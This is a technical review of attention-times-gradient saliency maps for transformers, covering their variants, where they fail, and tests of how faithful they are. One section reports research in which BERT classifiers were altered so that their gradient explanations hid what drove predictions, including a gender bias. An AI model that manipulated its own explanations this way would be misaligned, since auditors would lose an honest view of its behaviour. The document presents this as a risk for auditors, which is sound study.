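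But the rule ranks "minute" above "loved", even though "minute" only passed on what it had received. This happens because the rule counts the second link twice. The gradient for the first link already includes the second link's weight, and the multiplication brings the second link in again. The double counting also makes the ranking depend on scale. If "loved" started with 40 instead of 4, each link would score 4.8, so "loved" would get 23 and "minute" 4.8. If the scalar were the loss with its sign reversed, the factor 1 − p would enter once for every step of a route, so dividing by the total would no longer remove the effect of confidence. The scores are therefore useful for finding candidate words, but they don't reliably measure how much each one contributed.

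*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) describes an earlier version, which replaces the attention weights in the product with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method divides the output among the inputs of one layer after another and requires special code for every type of layer. The simpler rule did about equally well on an image classifier. The researchers removed the parts of images rated most relevant first, so lower accuracy is better. Average accuracy was 17.3 with the simpler rule, 17.0 with the earlier version and 20.1 with rollout, a modest gain over rollout for both. The gap was far larger on an object detector, where they used the maps to outline objects. Average precision was 13.1 with the simpler rule and 0.1 with rollout.

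### Replacing zero with another prompt

Deletion shows whether the model needs a connection, while a researcher may want to know why the model answered "Positive" here and "Negative" for a similar review. Attribution patching compares the two prompts directly. It is a gradient estimate of ordinary patching, and when applied to attention weights its score is

(A′_ij − A_ij) · ∂L/∂A_ij

where A′_ij is the weight of the same connection in the contrasting prompt. Setting A′_ij to zero gives back the deletion estimate. The method needs a forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, and the prompts must have matching positions.

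Suppose that in the three-token example the contrasting prompt has weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, so the label word and the text word swap weights. The estimated change in loss is (0.10 − 0.20) × (−1.133) = +0.113 for the label word and (0.20 − 0.10) × 0.378 = +0.038 for the text word. The actual changes are +0.124 and +0.039. The estimate for the label word is 9% too low. This error is smaller than the 16% for deletion because the step is half as long.

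Unlike the plain product, which takes the attention weights as given, this variant can show the effect of changing them. If "hated" replaces "loved" in the film prompt, the final token's attention may shift from "Positive" to "Negative", much as attention shifted in the "foo" and "bar" heads when Yu and Ananiadou swapped the labels. The patched scores measure how that shift affects the answer.

Patched attention weights can also miss the difference between the prompts entirely, because they show where attention changed but not where the content it carries changed. If the connection from "loved" to "minute" has the same weight as the one from "hated" to "minute", its score is 0, even though it carries the content that distinguishes the two reviews. A second map, made by applying the same formula to the value vectors or the heads' outputs with their own gradients, shows where that content changed.

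### Flow within a layer

All these formulas start from an attention weight, so they cannot separate what the attention part of a layer does from what the MLP does. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients to each part in turn. LIG stands for layer-wise integrated gradients, and it works in three steps:

1. For each head, measure how much every input token contributes to the head's output at a given position.
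2. Measure how much every head contributes to the vector at that position after the MLP.
3. Convert both sets of contributions to shares, multiply them along each route from token to head to output, and add up the heads.

Integrated gradients explain a single number, but a layer produces vectors. Suzuki and colleagues therefore use the length of the vector's change from the baseline to the actual input. They take gradients with respect to the token vectors that enter the layer, so the gradients include changes in the attention weights as well as in the content.

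To check the result, they also applied integrated gradients to the whole layer at once and measured the distance between the two sets of shares, using BERT on 1,700 sentences. The baseline for the attention part mattered most. The best combination had a distance of 0.214 from a whole-layer measurement whose baseline set every token equal to the destination token. With a whole-layer baseline of zero, the best distance was 0.769. That is large, since two sets of shares that each put everything on a different token are only 1.41 apart.

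Suzuki and colleagues caution against comparing these two distances because they use different references. The residual stream may explain part of the gap, because with a zero baseline the whole-layer measurement includes what a token passes to itself through that stream, while the measurement through the heads does not. With the destination token as the baseline, a token's contribution to itself is zero by construction, which removes the hardest part of the comparison.

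LIG measures what shaped a vector in the next layer, whether or not the model used that vector to predict the answer. It can therefore assign contributions at all 27 positions of the film prompt, even in the last layer. This makes LIG useful for studying how a layer processes text, but explaining why the model answered "Positive" requires a score that starts from the answer.

### Models that describe images

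A model that writes about an image makes a new prediction with every token, and some tokens, such as "the", have little to do with the image. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) adapts Chefer and colleagues' rule to such models. It gives more weight to heads that attend where the positive gradients are, and to layers that are deeper and have larger gradients. It produces one map per generated token and averages them, giving more weight to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate closely to the question.

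Shen tested GLIMPSE on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with the image regions that people had found useful for answering the same questions. The rank correlation was −0.15 for the original rule applied to all layers, 0.17 for the same rule applied to only the last 12 layers, and 0.25 for GLIMPSE. Agreement with people does not show that a map is faithful to the model, but GLIMPSE also did best among the automatic methods when Shen removed the highest-scoring image regions and measured the model's confidence.

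Most of the improvement depends on GLIMPSE's preference for deep layers. Without it, the correlation fell to −0.17. This preference is set in advance and gives a layer about 55 times the weight of one 20 layers below it, before gradients are taken into account. A GLIMPSE map can help locate the relevant part of an image, but it is not evidence that the late layers contributed most to the output.

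*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight. At each layer, it converts the final position's vector directly into a logit for the generated word and takes the gradient of that logit with respect to that layer's attention. Each head's weight is its largest gradient on an image token minus its largest gradient on a text token, or zero if the result is negative. It uses a similar comparison to give less weight to generated words that depend mainly on earlier text.

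Removing the image regions that DEX-AR ranked highest raised the uncertainty of BakLLaVA, an open model, much more than removing those that attention times gradient ranked highest (a score of 18.1 compared with 12.6). DEX-AR's advantage was small on a set of questions about images. With another model, PaliGemma, attention times gradient placed 23.5% of its total score on the relevant objects, compared with 20.4% for DEX-AR. Because DEX-AR changes the gradient, the heads and the treatment of words at once, the comparison does not show that leaving out the attention weight is an improvement.

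Bousselham and colleagues also restrict the map to what the final token reads directly. Each layer has its own logit and only the final position's row counts, so the map doesn't trace content back to the image if it travels from the image to the question and then to the final token. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues studied, that indirect route was the one that mattered.

The table compares the variants by what they need and what they cover:

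| Method | Baseline | Sign | Route covered | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | Zero weight, by extrapolation | Kept or dropped | One connection and its later effects | 1 |
| Self-attention attribution | Zero attention in one layer | Kept | One connection and its later effects | 20 per layer |
| Grad-SAM | None | Positive only | Separate connections, added up by token | 1 |
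| Attention rollout | None | None | All attention routes from the input | 0 |
| Chefer and colleagues (2021) | None | Positive only | All attention routes from the input | 1 |
| Attribution patching | Weights from another prompt | Kept | One connection and its later effects | 1 |
| LIG | Zero or the destination token's vector | Kept | One layer, including the MLP | About 32 for each vector explained |
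| GLIMPSE | None | Positive only | All attention routes, mainly in late layers | 1 per generated token |
| DEX-AR | None | Kept, then rescaled | Direct reading of the image | 1 short pass per layer and generated token |

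## When does the score mislead?

In the three-token example, the sink scores 0 and deleting its connection leaves the loss unchanged, but masking the connection lowers the loss by 0.301. Masking acts before the softmax, so the sink's weight of 0.70 is redistributed to the other two tokens in proportion to their weights. The label word's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.667 and the text word's from 0.10 to 0.333, which raises the probability of "Positive" from 0.62 to 0.84.

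### Weights in a row compete

A connection can matter because it takes attention from other connections, even if it carries no content. The score leaves this out because it holds the other weights fixed, while in a softmax, changing one weight always changes others.

The competition appears in the gradient one step earlier, at the number that enters the softmax. Call this number the attention logit, a_ij. Raising it raises A_ij at the rate A_ij(1 − A_ij) and lowers every other weight A_ik in the row at the rate A_ij A_ik. Adding up these effects with the chain rule gives

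∂L/∂a_ij = A_ij (∂L/∂A_ij − Σ_k A_ik ∂L/∂A_ik)

This derivation uses only the definition of the softmax, so it holds for any head. The sum on the right is the total score of the row, which is −0.189 in the example. The logit gradients are 0.70 × (0 + 0.189) = +0.132 for the sink, 0.20 × (−1.133 + 0.189) = −0.189 for the label word and 0.10 × (0.378 + 0.189) = +0.057 for the text word. (The label word's value matches the row total by coincidence.) The logit gradients in every row add up to zero, because adding the same number to all the attention logits doesn't change the softmax.

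The sink's positive value means more attention to it would raise the loss. Masking multiplies each of the other weights by 1/(1 − A_ij), so dividing a logit gradient by 1 − A_ij and reversing its sign gives a first-order estimate of the effect of masking.

| Source | Score | Logit gradient | Predicted change from masking | Actual change from masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0 | +0.132 | −0.440 | −0.301 |
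| Label word | −0.227 | −0.189 | +0.236 | +0.284 |
| Text word | +0.038 | +0.057 | −0.063 | −0.060 |

All three estimates have the right direction. The estimate for the sink is much too large because masking the sink more than triples the other weights, and a slope doesn't reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

Subtracting the attention weight A_ij times the row's total from each score gives the logit gradients without another backward pass, but only if the map is signed.

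The right experiment depends on the measure being tested. Deletion isolates what one source contributes, but it leaves weights that sum to less than 1, which the head never produces by itself. Masking keeps the sum at 1 by raising the weights on all the other sources, so its effect mixes the loss of one source with those gains. Someone who masked each of the three connections in turn would find that masking the sink had the largest effect, and might wrongly conclude that its score of 0 was a bad estimate of the effect of deletion.

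### The same model, written differently

The score also depends on how the model is written down. Add (1, 0) to every value vector in the example, and subtract (1, 0) from the head's output. The attention weights sum to 1, so the addition raises the output by exactly (1, 0) wherever the head attends, and the subtraction cancels it. The model computes the same function as before, but its scores are different:

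| Source | Original score | Score after rewriting | Logit gradient in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0 | −0.264 | +0.132 |
| Label word | −0.227 | −0.302 | −0.189 |
| Text word | +0.038 | 0 | +0.057 |

Adding a vector c to every value vector changes each score by A_ij (c · g_i). The connections with the largest attention weights change the most, so a large c makes the map resemble a heatmap of raw attention. This is also a derivation rather than an experimental finding.

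The new scores still estimate the effect of deletion reasonably well. In the rewritten model, deleting the sink raises the loss by 0.324, because the head loses 70% of the added constant while the model still subtracts all of it. But this means deletion has different effects in two versions of the same model. Masking has the same effect in both, because the remaining weights again sum to 1.

The logit gradient stays the same because the offset shifts every gradient in the row equally, and the formula subtracts their weighted average. It can also be written as

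∂L/∂a_ij = A_ij (v_j − o_i) · g_i

The score measures a source's value vector v_j relative to zero, while the gradient with respect to the attention logit measures it relative to the head's actual output o_i. The zero point depends on how the model is parameterized, but the difference between v_j and o_i does not.

This matters for models with value biases, which are learned vectors added to every value vector in a head. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves that a value bias adds the same constant to the attention output whatever the weights are. That constant can matter a lot to the model's predictions. Replacing the value biases of a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier with random numbers lowered its accuracy from 96% to 49%. Randomizing the key biases changed nothing, because a key bias shifts all the attention logits in a row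 equally.

The standard processing in TransformerLens, a popular library for studying language models, moves the constant value biases into a single output bias for the layer, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can change the saliency map. GPT-2 models have value biases, so if one person loads GPT2-XL with this processing and another loads it without, they can get different maps from the same prompt and formula.

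Moving the biases out of the value vectors before computing the scores is a sensible convention because it makes maps from different programs comparable. It still leaves the choice of zero open, since the remaining value vectors may share a large component. The gradient with respect to the attention logits doesn't depend on that choice.

### Connections that carry the same information

The logit gradient can miss tokens that substitute for each other, a weakness the plain score doesn't share. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Masking the first token moves all the attention to the second, and the output is still 1. The output falls only if both are masked, because the attention then moves to the third token.

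Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. They prove that when all the heavily weighted positions in an attention row have the same gradient at the weight, the gradient at the attention logit is close to zero, even if the gradients at the weights are large. In the formula above, if those positions have the same value vector, that vector is almost equal to o_i, so the difference between the two is close to zero. The plain score handles this case better because it gives both tokens the same substantial score, and deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0.5.

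To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by weight times gradient, and looked for rows where at least two weights exceeded 0.01 and had nearly equal gradients. They found such cases in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose to get a manageable set of examples. In Llama-3.2 1B, they removed the two largest attention logits in these rows, first one at a time and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

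GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes the backward pass so that the gradients better reflect these joint effects. It recomputes each softmax with the attention logits divided by 2, which flattens the weights and gives more weight to positions with different content. It also treats layer normalization as fixed. This normalization rescales the vector at each position to a standard size, so removing one component's contribution makes the others grow. Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but input times gradient gives 360 because it counts the input's effect through each factor in full.

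One benchmark keeps only the parts of a model that a method ranks highest and measures how well the model still performs. GIM averaged 2.13 on it, compared with 1.56 for the best rival with results on every task and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. On a second measure, which ignores the sign of the scores, GIM did only about as well as the best rival.

To test how much of this comes from correcting self-repair, Edin and colleagues removed each modification in turn and scored input tokens on six datasets with five models. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction worsens without the highest-ranked tokens, and sufficiency measures how much it worsens with only those tokens.

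| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the flattened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without fixed layer normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

(Averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, calculated from Edin and colleagues' results.)

The flattened softmax, the part meant to correct for self-repair, contributes very little here. The comparison wasn't repeated on the benchmark for model parts because of the resources it would take. There is good evidence that self-repair occurs, but only weak evidence that correcting for it improves attributions much.

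Joint effects are also the wrong thing to estimate for some purposes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effect of patching one attention head at a time. GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is partly expected, because GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several things together. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice of method depends on the causal question, and that GIM may be wrong to assume that all interacting attention logits change at once.

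The plain score can miss redundancy between heads. Suppose two heads each attend to "Positive" and each add 4 to the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, with nothing else affecting it. The probability of the right label is then 0.9997. Deleting one head's connection to "Positive" raises the loss by 0.018, while deleting both connections raises it by 0.693. The plain score for each connection predicts a rise of only 0.0013. Computing the scores from the logit difference fixes this case, since both connections then score 4.

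If a later head takes over when an earlier one stops reading the label, deleting the earlier head's connection to the label has only a small effect. Even a perfect estimate of single deletions would therefore give that connection a low score. Only an experiment that changes both heads can reveal the redundancy.

### Saturated heads in later layers

Gradients also fail when a softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all the attention is on one token. For example, a head might choose between two tokens, with the first token's attention logit 7 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is then 0.9991. If a different prompt lowered its logit by 10, its weight would fall to 0.047. But the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.009, because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point.

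The gradient in an attention-times-gradient score passes through the softmaxes in later layers, though not through the one that produced the weight being scored. In the film prompt, a connection from "loved" to the final token in an early layer may determine whether a later head attends to "Positive" or "Negative". If that later head gives "Positive" a weight of 0.999, almost no gradient passes back through its softmax. The connection from "loved" can then score close to zero, even though replacing "loved" with "hated" would have reversed the head's attention.

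Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem when they used attribution patching to score queries and keys. They replaced the gradient at a query with

Σ_k (A′_ik − A_ik) · ∂L/∂A_ik

where A′_ik is the weight that results from combining the query from a contrasting prompt with the original keys. This is the patched score for attention weights, added up over the row. Because the method recomputes the softmax, it captures the full change in attention and uses a slope only for what comes afterwards. A similar formula covers the keys, and correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

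They tested the correction on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt asked which country the city "Barcelona" is in, and its contrasting prompt used "Beijing" instead. In the largest model, ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often where the attention weights had changed a lot. The correction fixed most of these errors. However, it recomputes only the softmax that directly uses the query or key, so saturated heads in later layers can still hide an effect.

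Kramár and colleagues also describe errors from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the loss by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to +0.01, a tenth of the true value. To reduce such errors, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute results. This disturbs the cancellation, but the extra passes take more compute and the average loses the sign of the effect.

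They worry more about missed components than about false alarms, and the same priority makes sense for attention maps. A single deletion is enough to check a high-scoring cell, but nobody can check millions of low-scoring cells individually. As a partial safeguard, they patch random subsets of the low-scoring components and use the results to put a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

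Saturation is one form of a more general problem. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error in attribution patching to the curvature of the network after the patched component. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function at the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the curvature at the component made the estimates worse than making no correction.

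They therefore compute the second-order term for the whole network, the same kind of correction that improved the label word's estimate in the worked example. It takes one extra backward pass per component. A large change can be split into several smaller steps, with a correction at each. The results below are for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

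| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

(Errors from Zhang and Wang.)

The correction worked very well in Llama but barely helped for factual recall in Gemma. In Pythia, the change was so large that a single step overshot. An error of more than half the range shows that uncorrected gradients can be very unreliable for the heads that matter most.

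A large ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate is a useful sign that the estimate may be wrong. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.19 for the label word and 0.03 for the text word. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. For one head in GPT-2, the ratio was 1.32 and the gradient underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4.

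### Why the head attended

The score takes the attention weight as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attended to "Positive" instead of "Negative", which is often what a researcher most wants to know.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. They first train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few recurring patterns called features. A feature might be active on first names, for example, or on correct answers. Because an attention logit is a dot product of a query and a key, and each of these is a linear function of the residual stream, the logit splits into pairs of features:

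a_ij = Σ_m Σ_n x_mᵀ W y_n

Here x_m are the parts of the vector at the destination, y_n are the parts at the source, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The parts include a bias and a remainder that the features don't explain, and the formula leaves out the fixed scaling factor. The largest terms show which combination of features drew the head's attention.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method, which treated attention weights as fixed, showed a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer. Kamath and colleagues call this explanation unhelpful because it omits why the model attended to that word. Using the new method, the researchers found that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle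 feature from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

A map can also hide the step that decides the answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the color is red. In both cases, attention heads move information about the banana to later text, but one group attends to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A map that adds up all the heads in a layer could have a bright cell for "banana" in both prompts.

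Query-key attribution combines well with the logit gradient because its feature terms add up to the attention logit, and the gradient is taken with respect to that same logit. If one pair of features contributed 1.0 to the label word's attention logit in the three-token example, the logit gradient of −0.189 would predict that removing the pair raises the loss by 0.189, while the actual rise would be 0.152.

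The method explains each attention logit separately, but the attention weight depends on all of them. A head may attend to "Positive" mainly because something suppressed its attention to "Negative". Kamath and colleagues can see such negative terms by inspecting the other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. The method also requires trained autoencoders, so it takes much more work than a saliency map.

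### MLPs and the residual stream

An attention map has no cells for the MLP layers. When a model completes "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", an MLP may convert the city to the country at the position of "Barcelona" before attention moves the result to the final token. Or attention may move the city first, and a later MLP may convert it. A bright cell from "Barcelona" to the final token is compatible with either order.

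The score also omits the residual stream, so information can stay at "minute" for twenty layers without producing a score. The diagonal cells of a map show a head reading from its own position. The head adds what it reads to the stream separately, so these cells don't represent the residual path.

Kamath and colleagues include all three routes by splitting each link between features in neighboring layers into attention, MLP and residual parts. A simpler option is to extend the first-order estimate to the MLPs by multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, which the same backward pass provides. Kramár and colleagues score neurons similarly, but they multiply the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts. They use the value after the activation function because the loss is closer to linear in it. Zhang and Wang's results support that choice. Their second-order correction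 reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons scored before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons scored after it.

Scoring every neuron separately would produce 2.7 billion scores for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Single neurons are also often hard to interpret, so the total score for each MLP layer and position may be more useful alongside an attention map.

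### Gradients that hide what a model does

A developer can also make gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered BERT classifiers so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models still agreed with the originals on 99% of predictions about sentiment and 98% of predictions about whether one sentence follows from another. In the sentiment task, a gradient map ranked the first word as the most important in 8.3% of texts before the change and 99.5% after it.

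They also hid the gender bias of a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians. Its gradient maps gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more importance than the average word before the manipulation and 56% less afterward.

Integrated gradients were less affected by the manipulation. On the sentiment task, the share of texts in which they ranked the first word highest rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, although a stronger version of the manipulation raised it to 47.8%. Methods that don't use gradients, such as removing words and observing the output, are unaffected.

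These experiments used gradients at the input words rather than at the attention weights. Attention-times-gradient scores come from the same backward pass, so they are probably open to the same kind of manipulation, but the experiments did not test this. The risk is small for a researcher studying a public model that nobody had reason to disguise, but serious for an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide. Such an auditor should compare gradient maps with the results of a different kind of method.

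## How well do the maps predict what happens when the model is changed?

An attention-times-gradient score predicts roughly how much deleting a given connection will change the loss. This is easy to test for one connection, but most of the published tests removed whole heads or whole tokens instead. Several of them also tested a related measure rather than the product itself.

### Removing whole heads

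The oldest tests involve pruning attention heads. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by the absolute value of their total score, averaged over many inputs, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first, a tenth of the heads at a time. They used a large English-to-French translation transformer and a BERT model trained on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, with no noticeable loss of quality. Beyond that, quality dropped sharply. On three other BERT tasks, the limit was 50% to 60%.

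These figures overstate how good the ranking is, because most heads are dispensable anyway. When Michel and colleagues removed the 96 self-attention heads of the translation model's encoder one at a time, only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it. A ranking can therefore look good through many removals if it places a few important heads last.

They also tried ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. The gradient ranking gave better results, which is odd because the gradient is meant to estimate the effect of removal. The reason may be that the measured effects were changes in translation quality or accuracy, which are coarse and noisy for a single head, while the gradient uses the loss. Whatever the reason, a ranking can be good for pruning without accurately predicting the effect of removing a single head.

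Hao and colleagues repeated the comparison on BERT with their averaged gradients, using 200 examples to rank the heads. With 10% of the heads left, or about 14 of 144, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%. When the heads were ranked by the first-order score of Michel and colleagues, it was about 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Overall, Hao and colleagues describe the two methods as competitive. Averaging the gradient may not explain the whole gap at 10%, because Hao and colleagues also ranked each head by its single largest score instead of its total.

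Ranking heads is a much weaker test of the maps than ranking connections. Suppose a map swapped the scores for "Positive" and "Negative" within a row. The wrong label would get the higher score, but the head's total would stay the same, so pruning heads could not reveal the mistake. Averaging over hundreds of inputs also hides errors that would matter in a map of one prompt.

### Removing tokens

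To test a token ranking, researchers remove the highest-ranked tokens or keep only those, and both methods damage the input. Keeping a fifth of the film prompt might leave "joy Positive dull loved :", which is unlike almost anything in the model's training data. If the answer changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or it may be handling broken text badly. Changing attention weights causes a similar problem, since deleting a weight leaves a row that sums to less than 1.

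Removing a token to test a map can give the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this problem during training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so replacing a token with a mask removes its information while keeping the input familiar to the model. This method works only for models trained this way, and it covers removing tokens but not removing connections.

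### Does the sign match the effect?

Most removal tests ignore whether a token helped or hurt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked this for attention times gradient itself in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each input, they removed the token with the largest absolute score and measured the change in the model's confidence in its answer. Removing a token with a positive score should lower confidence, so they counted a violation if confidence rose. They averaged the results over three ways of removing the token: cutting it out, setting the attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask.

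| Score | Yelp reviews | AGNews | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention times absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention times sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

(Share of inputs with a violation, from Liu and colleagues.)

The unsigned maps in the third row don't show whether a token supports or opposes the model's answer. Taking the absolute value of the gradient makes every score positive, but in the text models, which have one attention weight per token, it doesn't change which score is largest in magnitude. So in 15% of the Yelp reviews, the top token worked against the model's answer. With the sign kept, only 2% of the reviews were violations of any kind, so the sign correctly marked the top token as opposing the answer in at least 13% of the reviews.

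This is the best published evidence for keeping the sign, though it comes from easy conditions. The text models were small recurrent or convolutional networks with one attention layer. The violation rate was about 14 points higher on transformers that answer questions about images, where Liu and colleagues computed the product from the last attention layer only. The rule of Chefer and colleagues, which combines all layers, did better there. Adding layers to the text models also raised the rate for nearly every method. Liu and colleagues tested no decoder-only model, and testing the direction of one token's effect does not assess the sizes of the scores or the order of the other tokens.

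### Decoder-only models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three classification tasks and two open-ended writing tasks. These models are closer to the ones that most maps describe.

They started from a flaw in an earlier measure, which blanks out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. A method that gives high scores to everything then keeps more words than one that gives high scores to a few. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and a common gradient method kept 20, so the comparison was partly about how many words each method had left in place. Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that

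(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens, s_i is a score between 0 and 1, and π is the share of tokens to keep. Every method now keeps the same expected share, and the test repeats for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

Their own method, Grad-ELLM, is a close relative of the product. In each layer it gives token i the score

max(0, λ_i (v_i · g))

where g is the gradient of the predicted token's logit with respect to the attention output at the final position. If λ_i is the attention weight, this is essentially the final token's row of an attention-times-gradient map with the negative scores removed. In the main version, λ_i is instead the dot product of query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens.

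When the test removed the high-scoring tokens, the main version of Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models. On one model it averaged 0.919, against 0.887 for the next best method and 0.768 for attention weights. But this lead comes from a single dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.4 because the measure can exceed 1. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 and attention weights 0.57. On the other model, the lead was only 0.520 to 0.517. When the test kept the high-scoring tokens instead, no method was clearly best, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the tokens remained.

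In an appendix, Huang and Chan tested the version that uses ordinary attention weights, which is the closest to the plain product of attention and gradient. They removed or restored tokens in order of their scores and recorded how often the model's answer differed from its original answer.

| Ranking | Llama, removing tokens (higher is better) | Llama, restoring tokens (lower is better) | Mistral, removing | Mistral, restoring |
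|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| Attention weight, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Grad-ELLM with ordinary attention weights | 0.284 | 0.158 | 0.270 | 0.176 |
| Blanking out each token and measuring the effect | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |

(Averages over three classification tasks, from Huang and Chan.)

Grad-ELLM does much better than random, but it isn't clearly better than raw attention, and on Mistral it is worse in both tests. The comparison even favors Grad-ELLM somewhat, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers to sum based on what worked best for each model and dataset. One likely reason for the weak result is that Grad-ELLM, like DEX-AR, counts only the information the final token gets directly from each position, while removing a word also removes the information it passes on through other positions. The results are therefore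 stronger evidence against using the final token's row to rank words than against the scores of single connections.

### Better than random tokens?

Removing a large part of a text nearly always harms the model's prediction, so a big drop is weak evidence for a map unless removing random tokens does less harm. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) includes this comparison. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, measures how much of the prediction remains, and repeats this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

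Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights (averaged over all layers and heads) and gradients, but not the product of the two. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks and on sentiment in six other languages. They tried both cutting out the unwanted tokens and replacing them with tokens from other texts.

Cutting tokens out and replacing them could give opposite results. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when tokens were cut out and 42.6% when they were replaced. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, and this agreement is much better evidence than either number alone.

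When Basu and Chakraborty cut tokens out of the English texts, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. They call all 18 "anti-faithful", which is too strong, because half are within five points of chance. Still, a method for finding important words should not be near chance so often. Results also varied with the language (for attention, from 16% for GPT-2 in French to 83% for Qwen in German) and even with the wording of the prompt. On one sentiment task, GPT-2's win rate for attention ranged from 43% to 73% over five phrasings of the same request, so a good result with one prompt template may not hold for another.

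### Tests with a known answer

Another approach avoids removal by using cases where the experimenters know what the model relied on. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradict what the models learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answers "Newport" relied on memory. Other prompts contain two such passages with different false answers.

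Sun and colleagues then asked how well the five highest scores reveal which source the model used. They compared four methods on five models, from GPT2-XL to Qwen2.5-7B: replacing one token at a time, integrated gradients on the input, the attention of one head in the last layer, and their own MechLight. None of these is attention times gradient. MechLight finds the head that contributes most directly to the difference between the logits of the two candidate answers and shows that head's attention weights. It uses the effect on the answer only to choose a head, while attention times gradient also uses it to weight each connection within the head.

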